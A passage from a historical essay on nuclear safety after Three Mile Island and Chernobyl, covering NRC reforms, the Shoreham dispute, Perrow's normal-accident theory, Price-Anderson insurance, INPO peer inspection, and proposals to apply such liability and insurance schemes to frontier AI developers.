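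After the accident the NRC suspended new construction permits and operating licences. Utilities expected to complete thirty-eight reactors by the end of 1982, and Carter asked the agency to end the pause within six months. In February 1980 it allowed a new plant to load fuel and run tests at low power. In August it issued the first full-power licence since the accident, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion at 12% to build a plant paid $10 million a month in interest while the finished plant waited for a licence.

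The NRC published its action plan in May 1980, and in November it listed the measures that plants had to carry out. Control rooms needed instruments that showed directly whether the relief valve was open and warned when the core was short of water. Plants had to control hydrogen, monitor radiation better and have an engineer available on every shift to advise the operators. Operators faced stricter examinations and more practice on simulators. A new NRC office began collecting reports of faults from every plant to spot warnings like the earlier incident at Davis-Besse.

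The NRC had begun stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1977, and after the accident it extended the programme to every plant. At least two inspectors now live near each plant and work there full time. Utilities also set up their own institute to inspect one another's plants.

Walker writes that the new rules added significantly to the cost of plants under construction. High interest rates and falling productivity raised costs at the same time, so the effect of the action plan is hard to isolate. The plan can explain very little of the first large rise in the Energy Information Administration's figures, because most reactors begun in 1968 or 1969 were finished before the accident. It could explain some of the later rise, because reactors begun in 1974 or 1975 were less than halfway through their construction time when the accident happened.

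Plants ran better afterwards. In the 1970s American reactors produced about 50 to 60% of the electricity they could have produced by running all the time, and a decade later they produced 70%. Emergency shutdowns and workers' radiation doses fell steadily from the mid-1980s. The rules were probably not the only cause, since owners were also learning and had good financial reasons to keep expensive plants running.

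### Emergency plans and the Shoreham plant

The confusion over evacuation had shown that neither the NRC nor Pennsylvania was ready for a serious accident. In August 1980, the NRC ruled that it would not license a new plant without a satisfactory emergency plan. State and local governments were to prepare for direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles of a plant, and for contaminated food and water within about fifty.

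The NRC had no power to make those governments cooperate. Several members of Congress warned that a state could stop a plant by refusing to submit a plan. But in July 1979 the Senate had narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write the plans itself, because senators considered this an intrusion on the states' responsibilities. The NRC went ahead, hoping that local officials would act as partners.

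In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a reactor at Shoreham, about 60 miles east of Manhattan. It expected to spend about $75 million and finish in 1973, but it later enlarged the design from about 540 to 820 megawatts and did not receive a construction permit until 1973. The plant was nearly complete in February 1983, when the Suffolk County legislature voted that residents could not evacuate safely. Long Island is narrow, and people living east of the plant would have had to drive past it to escape. The county also argued that people who had not been told to leave would flee anyway and block the roads, because far more people had fled Three Mile Island than the governor had advised to leave. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county.

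The company wrote a plan in which its own employees would direct traffic, but a state court ruled that they had no legal authority to do so. In 1985 the NRC let the reactor run at up to 5% of full power, which was enough to contaminate it and make it more expensive to dismantle. In 1987 the NRC changed its rule so that it could approve a company's plan without local cooperation, on the assumption that officials who refused to plan would still do their best in a real emergency. It issued Shoreham a full-power licence under the new rule in April 1989.

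By then the company had agreed, in February 1989, to hand the plant to the state for $1 in return for rate increases that would keep the company solvent. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion and never sold any power commercially. Prices nearly quadrupled between 1966 and 1989, so the cost after inflation was roughly twenty times the first estimate, for a plant one and a half times as large as first planned. Workers finished dismantling the reactor in 1994, while customers continued to pay for it.

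Shoreham shows that the emergency planning rule could give a county an effective veto over a finished plant, at least until 1987. But the rule did not cause most of the overrun, because the company had spent most of the money before the dispute stopped the plant. State regulators blamed the company's managers for about a quarter of the cost. The crankshaft of an emergency diesel generator also broke during tests in 1983, causing a delay unrelated to evacuation.

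The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire met similar resistance from Massachusetts, whose border is less than ten miles away. The NRC used the revised rule to license it in 1990, and it is still running. Shoreham is the only finished American plant that opponents stopped in this way.

### Perrow's normal accidents and the reply

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had been a consultant to the Kemeny commission, thought that better training and rules could not solve the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies, including nuclear reactors, will inevitably have serious accidents because their designs combine two features, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last,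 with little slack and no good way to pause. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people usually have time to correct a mistake, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can see what is going wrong.

Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, however rare they are. Safety devices may not help, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest. The relief valve that drained coolant from the reactor at Three Mile Island was a safety device. Perrow also thought the two features made contradictory demands on an organisation. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a fault is puzzling, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time to experiment, so they must carry out set instructions at once. Perrow concluded that no organisation could do both, and that society should therefore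 abandon nuclear power.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous technologies with very few serious accidents. They observed air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and flight operations on American aircraft carriers. On the carriers, officers gave orders by rank in routine work, but when the deck was busy, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, had several people watch for the same errors, and praised those who reported their own mistakes. The researchers took this as evidence that an organisation can combine central discipline with local judgement, which Perrow had thought impossible.

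Their evidence has limits too. A carrier crew lands aircraft thousands of times a year and sees its errors at once, whereas a reactor crew may never face a serious accident. The navy also does not have to earn a profit. Researchers who choose organisations for their good records cannot tell how many others used the same practices and failed.

The earlier incident at Davis-Besse is strong evidence against treating Three Mile Island as a normal accident. Engineers had already seen the same sequence of events and written down how to stop it, so the operators could have learned it before the accident. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that ordinary management failures caused Three Mile Island. Perrow could answer that large organisations receive far more warnings than they can act on, and that the important ones stand out only afterwards. This is true, but it makes the accident a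 failure to sort warnings, and organisations can get better at sorting them.

Perrow also predicted that, barring great luck, a severe accident would breach a reactor's containment within ten years. Walker notes that this did not happen. American reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown on the scale of Three Mile Island. If such meltdowns occurred at a rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 2%. But the record is too short to show whether the rate is closer to one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, so it does not refute Perrow's claim that such accidents must eventually happen.

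### What the accident added to the decline

Utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident, and they continued to finish plants after it. The NRC licensed more than forty reactors during the 1980s.

The accident did more harm to projects already in trouble. Owners of half-built plants had to pay for changes and delays when they could least afford to borrow, and some decided to stop. Lenders also learned from it that a utility could lose a new reactor in a morning. Cleaning up Three Mile Island took until 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Many Americans who had been unsure about new plants also came to oppose them, which made it easier for local politicians to fight plants like Shoreham.

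Without the accident, more of the half-built plants would probably have opened, but utilities would have ordered few new reactors in the years that followed, because they still had more capacity than they needed and reactors had become very expensive. Orders might have returned in the late 1980s if electricity demand had recovered and the public had stayed supportive, but the accident made such a return less likely.

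### The restart of unit 1

The plant's first reactor, which was already shut down for refuelling on the day of the accident, was undamaged, but the NRC kept it closed for six and a half years. A local group won an appeals court ruling that the agency must consider the psychological effects of restarting it, but the Supreme Court overturned that ruling in 1983. The owner also caused some of the delay, because investigators found that its supervisors had cheated in their licensing examinations. The NRC approved the restart in May 1985 by four votes to one, and the reactor returned to service that October.

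It closed again in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. The owner, Constellation, now plans to reopen it as the Crane Clean Energy Center and sell its output to Microsoft under a twenty-year agreement. In June 2026 federal energy regulators let the company transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). NRC officials told a public meeting in July that the plant was on course to produce power by the middle of 2027, but some residents remained worried, according to The Express' *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses toward 2027* (2026).

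The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). At that point, Constellation still needed the agency to approve an exemption and three licence changes. The federal government has lent the company $1 billion for the 835-megawatt reactor. The licence would run until April 2034, and Constellation plans to seek an extension to 2054.

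## Accident insurance and industry self-inspection

The Three Mile Island accident cost the plant's liability insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. They paid under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which determines who compensates the public after a reactor accident and limits the total. The accident also led the utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and shows the grades to all their chief executives. Some writers on AI want its developers to adopt similar arrangements.

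### Why reactors needed a special law

Insurers price most risks from records of past claims, but in the mid-1950s reactors had almost no record. A single accident might also cost more than any insurer could pay. WASH-740, the AEC's study of the worst case, estimated property damage at $7 billion. Insurers usually stay out of the market when a new risk is that large, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), a paper on AI insurance that draws heavily on nuclear history. Utilities mostly refused to build reactors without affordable cover. Manufacturers wanted protection too, because accident victims could sue the maker of a faulty part.

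The insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover for a large reactor. The Act required owners to buy it, promised another $500 million from the federal government, and capped everyone's liability at the total of $560 million. This was 8% of the damage in WASH-740's worst case.

The Act also makes the reactor's owner responsible for all damages that courts award to the public, whoever caused the accident. If a manufacturer's valve sticks open and causes an accident, the owner's insurance pays the victims. This arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, lets insurers put all their nuclear money behind one policy instead of holding some back for claims against each supplier. After a severe radioactive release, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that it was careless. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear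 accidents, so a family with a contaminated house cannot claim on its home insurance.

### Who would pay for a $10 billion accident

The first layer of compensation is still private insurance, now set at $500 million for each site under federal regulations (eCFR). The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

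Congress added the second layer in 1975. Nobody pays into it in advance. If an accident uses up the first layer, the owners of every large reactor in the country share the remaining cost equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), 95 reactors take part, including one that has closed.

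Suppose one reactor has an accident that does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's insurance pays the first $500 million, and the rest falls on the 95 reactors:

$9.5 billion / 95 = $100 million per reactor

Owners would take just over four years to pay at the maximum yearly instalment. A company with twenty reactors would owe $2 billion for an accident at someone else's plant. A federal court would have to approve a plan setting out which victims to pay first, as it must whenever payments exceed about $2.3 billion, or 15% of the available money.

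| Damage from one reactor | Site insurance | Charge per reactor | Total from all reactors | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $100 million | $9.5 billion | None |
| $30 billion | $0.5 billion | $165.9 million | $15.8 billion | $13.7 billion |
| $90 billion | $0.5 billion | $165.9 million | $15.8 billion | $73.7 billion |

The last two rows include a 5% surcharge that owners pay when claims exceed the normal maximum. The industry's liability therefore stops at about $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress must decide whether to provide more relief, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

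The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, a little over half that amount.

No American accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance. At Three Mile Island, where $140 million was available, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. This is good evidence that the scheme can pay small claims quickly. But nobody knows whether the second layer would work as well, because a severe accident might lead the NRC to close other reactors just as their owners had to start paying.

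### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics call the liability limit a subsidy because it spares reactor owners part of the cost of the worst accidents, which makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is. Supporters reply that victims get an assured source of money, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, and that the scheme has cost taxpayers little. Both claims can be true, because a promise to cover a rare loss costs nothing until the loss happens but still has value to the company that receives it.

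The value of the liability limit depends on the chance of an accident that exceeds it. The $90 billion accident in the table would leave $73.7 billion uncovered. If such an accident happened once in 100,000 years of running a reactor, the uncovered cost would average about $740,000 per reactor per year. If it happened once in 10,000 years, the average would be $7.4 million, or roughly a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a large reactor.

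These sums are small compared with the cost of building a plant, but a private insurer would charge more. It would require much more than the average loss to cover a claim that could bankrupt it, and it might refuse at any price. The industry still considers the limit a condition for building new reactors. Critics can fairly ask why the limit is necessary if the risk is as low as the industry believes. The best answer is that investors and insurers fear a very large loss even when its average yearly cost is low.

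The limit could also make owners less careful. In a short essay on applying the nuclear scheme to AI, Reddy points out that once a possible loss exceeds everything a firm owns, further spending on safety no longer reduces what the firm expects to pay. Bankruptcy would have this effect even without a legal limit. In the $10 billion example, the owner of the failed reactor owes $100 million for it, the same amount other owners owe for each of their reactors.

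The owner of a plant that has an accident also loses the plant and has to clean it up. After Three Mile Island, where the cleanup cost about $1 billion, the NRC began requiring insurance for this too, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. NEIL is a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, so the utilities pay for one another's carelessness and have a reason to want to know how well the other plants are run.

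### INPO's inspections and grades

The Kemeny commission, President Carter's inquiry into Three Mile Island, told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) two months later, in December 1979. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that ran an American power reactor had belonged to it continuously since then.

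The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that a team of about 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another one or two reviewing their findings and writing the report. They watched crews do simulator exercises and judged management and training as well as equipment.

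INPO avoided writing its reports as checklists because it did not want plants to treat compliance as the goal. The Kemeny commission had criticised the industry for that habit. INPO also paid its staff as much as the utilities did, which a government agency usually cannot afford.

INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president shows every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private meeting. In 2011 there were 26 chief executives. About 40% of sites had a 1, most of the others a 2, and 10 to 15% a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

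INPO and its members keep the grades and reports confidential. When a finding might help other plants, INPO circulates it without naming the site. Secrecy makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the inspectors are too lenient. However, INPO meets with the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants.

NEIL may also read the results, and it charges lower premiums to sites with the best ones. It requires policyholders to belong to INPO or prove they have equivalent oversight, and no company has ever tried the second option. A utility that left INPO could therefore lose the insurance the NRC requires.

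### The Peach Bottom shutdown

INPO struggled to get Philadelphia Electric to improve safety at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant the company ran in Pennsylvania. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported safety problems throughout the plant, including employees asleep on the job. The company drew up an improvement plan in 1985 and a more comprehensive one in 1986, but problems continued. INPO responded with more inspections, meetings and critical letters.

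On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut down both reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", according to TMIA, a local watchdog group. The company then submitted a plan to restart the reactors, which an industry panel convened by INPO condemned as seriously flawed. In 1988 several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

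The oil spill commission treated this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real influence. It is also evidence of how much INPO depended on the NRC. More than two years of inspections and pressure had not fixed the plant, and the reactors kept running until the NRC ordered them to stop. Trout adds that INPO got the executives removed by leaking damaging information about the company to the NRC.

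### Why the operators accepted inspection

In *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of American nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, Rees attributes INPO's success to the danger each operator posed to the rest. Before the accident, utilities took little interest in how others ran their plants. Afterwards they understood that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so even a chief executive with excellent reactors had good reason to care about the worst one in the country.

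The timing supports Rees's emphasis on reputation over shared insurance costs. The second layer of Price-Anderson made every owner liable for accidents at other plants from 1975, and Reddy suggests that this liability helped create INPO. But the utilities did not create INPO until 1979, after an accident that never came close to triggering the liability.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to expose poor practices at both companies. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two sides to settle, and that the settlement stopped further disclosures.

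Rees and the scholar Neil Gunningham later argued that INPO also needed a constant threat of stricter government regulation. A utility that ignored its peers could expect the NRC to step in, and an industry that failed to control its worst members could expect more rules for everyone. Peach Bottom fits this account well.

Critics worried that the industry was influencing its overseers. POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, took the title of its report *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. The Union of Concerned Scientists questioned whether INPO could be impartial when the industry funded it, and faulted it for inspecting some plants too leniently. In 2002, after more than two decades of INPO's oversight, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel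 lid of the reactor vessel. INPO called this a defining moment for the industry.

According to INPO's 2007 report, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its possible output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007, a typical plant produced more than 91% and usually had no automatic shutdowns. The NRC's stricter rules and the owners' financial interest also contributed to this improvement. INPO has kept its official standing, and it co-wrote the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) with the NRC, which the United States prepared for review by other countries.

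### Insurance proposals for AI developers

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed applying the main features of Price-Anderson to frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for harm from "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, even if nobody could prove it was careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance. Trout expected insurers to study the risks, monitor developers, advise them on safety and even lobby for stricter rules.

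The 2025 paper examines the more basic question of whether insurance makes a dangerous activity safer. Insurance can make people less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their clients, and by charging risky ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout expects this to work best for rare catastrophes that harm outsiders. Insurers add less when a product fails often, because customers already punish the company that makes it. Some studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm, while cover for frequent minor pollution sometimes increased it.

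Trout also changed his mind about the main problem. The 2024 scheme was partly a response to the risk that developers would be unable to pay for a catastrophe. By 2025 he had concluded that the largest technology companies could absorb a $20 billion claim, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that several start-ups could not. He thought Anthropic might be an exception, because it could perhaps raise more money if its investors stayed confident. He now puts more weight on the race between developers, too little spending on safety research, and founders who underestimate the danger.

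Trout's preferred law would require a few leading developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. They could not use insurers they owned, because such an insurer would have little reason to restrain its owner. But insurers told Trout they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover at an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the limit, and he doubts they would offer much more than $500 million.

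Insurance cover of $300 million would cost $24 million a year at a premium rate of 8%, but less than $700,000 at the rate of about 0.2% that nuclear plants pay. Trout therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer like NEIL. If they refused, the government would threaten to make insurers create a joint pool, like the one that covers reactor sites.

Trout supports a mutual insurer by pointing out that the nuclear pool was already insuring Three Mile Island before the accident, whereas NEIL and INPO came afterwards and had a better record. This is weak evidence, because the accident and the NRC's new rules changed the industry at the same time. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance. The company did not pay for the research, but it would probably benefit if the law required AI insurance.

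### How well AI meets the nuclear conditions

A liability scheme works only if victims can show who caused their loss. A reactor accident happens at a known place, and instruments can measure the radiation. Even so, the people who sued over Three Mile Island lost because they could not prove a large enough dose. Tracing harm from an AI system would often be harder. Reddy gives the example of a biological attack where a model's answers were only one of several steps. The essay suggests requiring developers to keep enough information to reconstruct events and having courts presume causation in some cases. Those measures might work if an AI agent disabled a power grid and left records of its actions. They would do little for harm that builds up slowly from many systems, and Trout accepts that insurance is a poor tool for such harm.

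Having few leading AI developers makes it easier to form a mutual insurer, but it also means fewer companies share a loss. If five developers replaced the 95 reactors in the earlier example, each would owe $1.9 billion instead of $100 million. The richest could afford this, but a smaller member might not.

Competition is a bigger obstacle to copying INPO in AI. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by lending inspectors to one another. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The oil spill commission found a similar obstacle to copying INPO for offshore drilling, where companies used more varied technology and worried about exposing trade secrets or breaking antitrust law. It still recommended a safety institute, but insisted that it be separate from the industry's lobbying group.

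It is unclear whether AI developers share a reputation as utilities did. Trout thinks a disaster caused by one developer could turn the public and governments against all of them. But customers could also switch to a competitor, which the customers of a local electric utility could seldom do. A government that considered AI essential to the economy or national security might help the industry recover. Developers would then have less reason to police one another, particularly if no regulator could stop a dangerous model as the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

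The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the existing body most like INPO. It publishes guidance on managing severe risks. Trout wrote in December 2025 that it had "a very long way to go" to resemble INPO. At that time it did not send teams into its members' companies or grade them in front of one another. The forum formed before any AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, so developers can act earlier than the utilities did, but they do not yet have the shared fear that made chief executives accept INPO's grades.

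Insurers must also be able to tell safer companies from riskier ones. The nuclear pool's engineers inspect plants and add surcharges for weaknesses, and their ratings broadly agree with those of the NRC and INPO. But the pool has studied a stable technology. AI systems change much faster, and nobody has a record of catastrophic AI losses from which to estimate how often they occur. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, drawing on cyber insurance, doubt that insurers could judge how risky a particular AI developer is. Trout replies that insurers could still require specific precautions, and that even a crude premium based on company size would discourage companies from expanding too quickly.

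The nuclear record gives only modest support to the idea that insurers can price catastrophes. Trout cites a 1981 study that used premiums to infer the accident rate insurers expected, about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years. WASH-1400 had put the rate at one in 20,000. He considers the insurers' figure more accurate because of a later NRC study of actual events. But at that rate, there should have been roughly ten such accidents in the more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979, and there have been none. Plants became safer, and premiums also have to cover expenses and profit. The insurers were cautious enough to stay profitable, which does not require an accurate estimate of the risk.

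Nuclear insurers also never had to pay the full cost of the largest accidents, because their policies had a limit. A $2 billion AI policy, or even a $20 billion one, would cover only a small part of the damage from an engineered pandemic, and no commercial insurer could cover human extinction. Reddy therefore argues that AI would need a government guarantee above the insured amount, as nuclear power did. Trout hopes that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also reduce the chance of the largest ones.

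By late 2025, start-ups such as Armilla AI and Trout's employer were selling insurance for AI, as were large companies including Munich Re and Chubb. These policies covered small and medium losses from faulty products, such as those caused by a chatbot's mistakes. Trout sees little need for the law to require such cover. Other insurers were adding AI exclusions to their general policies, and existing cover almost always excluded failures of critical infrastructure, so businesses had almost no cover for an AI catastrophe.

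## The Chernobyl accident and reactor construction outside the United States

On April 26, 1986, explosions destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. It was the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. Unlike Three Mile Island, it killed workers within weeks and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Several Western countries were no longer starting construction on new reactors when it happened, although many writers say the accident ended reactor construction in the West.

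### A test at low power

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design. In a light-water reactor, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction weakens if the water boils away. An RBMK is also cooled by water, but graphite slows its neutrons, and the water absorbs some of them. When the water turns to steam it absorbs fewer, so the chain reaction can speed up and boil more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where "void" means a steam bubble.

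Well under 1% of the neutrons in a reactor emerge seconds after an atom splits instead of immediately. This fraction, written β, makes a reactor slow enough to control. If the chain reaction is boosted by more than β, power can multiply many times within a second. Analysts calculated after the accident that losing all the cooling water in an RBMK in routine operation would boost the reaction by four to five times β. The design documents had given the void coefficient as negative, meaning that replacing cooling water with steam would weaken the reaction.

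The staff wanted to find out whether a turbine that had lost its steam supply would spin long enough to power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They began reducing power on April 25 and disconnected the emergency cooling system that afternoon. They held the reactor at half power until late evening because the regional grid needed the electricity. At reduced power, xenon-135, a waste product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel.

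Soon after midnight, the reactor's heat output fell to 30 megawatts, about 1% of normal. The test plan called for 700 megawatts, but the operators could raise the output only to 200, and they had to pull almost all the control rods out of the core to keep the reaction going. They went ahead with the test anyway. Because the reactor was making little steam, not much cooler water was returning from the turbines, and the water entering the core was close to boiling.

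The test began at 1:23 a.m. Four of the eight main pumps drew their power from the slowing turbine, so the flow of cooling water fell and more of it boiled. Less than a minute later the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the control rods into the core.

Each rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. With the rod fully raised, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite at the bottom of the core. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the shutdown at first sped up the reaction in the lower core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in, and power surged long before that.

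The RBMK had no containment building around the whole reactor. The enclosure around the core could withstand steam from two broken fuel channels, out of more than 1,600. During the accident, many more broke at once, and the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover plate, which tore open the remaining channels. The core burned in the open air for more than a week. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the accident contaminated 3,110 square kilometres badly enough to require evacuation.

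### The 1986 report and the 1992 revision

Soviet experts presented their account in Vienna that August, at a meeting called by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes nuclear power and publishes safety standards. The agency's safety advisers based their *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) largely on what they heard there. They accepted the Soviet view that the operators had caused the accident by breaking a series of rules. The Soviet experts had not told the advisers about the flaw in the control rods.

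Two Soviet commissions later produced new evidence, and the advisers revised their conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

| Operators' action | View in 1986 | View in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Disconnecting emergency cooling | Broke the rules | The chief engineer could allow it, and did; no effect on the accident |
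| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | Removed a step that would have saved the reactor | Required at low power; a shutdown then might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Leaving too few control rods in the core | Broke the rules | Broke the rules, and was more dangerous than anyone had realised |

The last rule required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. The operators thought its purpose was to keep power evenly spread, and did not know that it also limited the void effect. They probably did not know the current rod equivalent either. A computer about 50 metres from the control desk took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and the computer had become unreliable during the test.

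The advisers now put more weight on the reactor's design, but they still criticised the operators for improvising a new test in a reactor whose condition was very different from the one planned. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who supervised the test and later went to prison for it, disputed the revision in Nuclear Engineering International, rejecting the idea that the high flow of coolant had made water boil at the bottom of the core. He had an interest in defending the staff, but the advisers admitted that they did not know for certain what had started the surge.

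Warnings preceded the Chernobyl accident, as they had at Three Mile Island. In 1975 an accident damaged the core of the first RBMK at Leningrad, and showed in retrospect that a local surge in the chain reaction could harm the reactor. The staff at Chernobyl never learned its cause. The Soviet government generally kept such accidents secret, but the IAEA's advisers blamed poor communication between the organisations running the plants and did not allege a deliberate cover-up.

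The second warning came in 1983, when staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered that inserting the control rods could speed up the reaction. The RBMK's chief design engineer told the other plants and promised to change the rods but never did, so secrecy cannot explain the failure to act. People apparently assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. A strong regulator might have insisted on the change, but the Soviet one had little independence. Officials had approved the RBMK even though it broke many of their own design rules.

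### Estimates of the number of deaths

The official count soon after the accident was 31 dead and 203 in hospital with acute radiation sickness, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1987). Authorities evacuated 135,000 people. By 2005, doctors had found more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer among people exposed as children or teenagers, many of whom had drunk contaminated milk. About 15 of the thyroid cancer patients had died by then.

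Estimates of later cancer deaths range from a few thousand to nearly a million. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and the three worst-affected countries, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization included several million residents of other contaminated areas and projected about 9,000. A team led by the epidemiologist Elisabeth Cardis also included the rest of Europe and projected 16,000 deaths by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Greenpeace published an estimate of about 93,000.

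These projections differ partly because they cover different populations. They also rely on the usual assumption that even very small doses cause some cancers. The IAEA Bulletin put the total dose in the European part of the Soviet Union at no more than 29 million person-rem, which is the number of people multiplied by their average dose in rem (1 rem is 1,000 millirem). At five deaths per 10,000 person-rem, the rate used earlier for Three Mile Island, that gives

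29,000,000 × (5/10,000) = 14,500 deaths

Much of this total comes from tiny doses to very large numbers of people, so the projection falls sharply if such doses are harmless. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation refused to project deaths from low doses because it considered the uncertainty too great.

The figure of nearly a million deaths comes from a 2009 book by Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues, who attributed higher death rates in contaminated regions to radiation. It is much less credible than the others, because death rates also rose in uncontaminated parts of the former Soviet Union as its economy collapsed. A toll in the thousands or low tens of thousands is plausible, but researchers could distinguish hardly any of those deaths from the many millions of other cancer deaths in the same populations.

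### International inspection without sanctions

The IAEA's advisers coined the term "safety culture" in 1986 for the attitudes and practices that make safety the first priority of everyone who designs, runs or regulates a plant. In 1992 they wrote that the whole Soviet nuclear industry had lacked it. The idea directed attention to managers as well as operators. But safety culture is hard to measure, and after an accident almost any failure can count as evidence that it was poor.

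Soviet engineers also added fixed neutron absorbers to the remaining RBMKs and raised the fuel's enrichment to weaken the void effect, and they made the shutdown system faster.

The first response outside the Soviet Union was two treaties, signed in 1986, on reporting accidents and helping the countries affected. The Soviet government had taken two days to acknowledge the accident, by which time Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. The IAEA was also offering safety reviews, in which about ten specialists would spend three weeks at a plant, but only if the government asked.

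In 1989 the companies and agencies that ran the world's reactors founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) at a meeting in Moscow. Like INPO, it sends staff from other plants to inspect a site and keeps their reports confidential. But unlike INPO, which had the NRC behind it, WANO had no single strong regulator to back it, because its members answered to dozens of governments, some with weak regulators.

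Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it took effect in 1996. Each member state must have a regulator that is effectively separate from any body promoting nuclear power. If a state cannot make an existing plant safe enough, it should close the plant as soon as practical, although it may consider its energy needs and the social and economic effects in setting the date. Every three years, each state submits a report on its own plants, which the other members read and question at a review meeting.

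The convention has no inspectors or penalties, and discussions at its meetings are confidential. Its drafters expected states to comply out of a shared interest in safety and because they would have to answer to their peers. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment with stricter design requirements, but the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2015.

Peer review may have improved many plants, but governments closed the most worrying Soviet-designed reactors in return for money or European Union membership. Lithuania agreed to shut down both reactors at Ignalina to join the EU, and Bulgaria and Slovakia made similar promises about older plants. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000 after Western governments promised financial help.

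### Construction before and after Chernobyl

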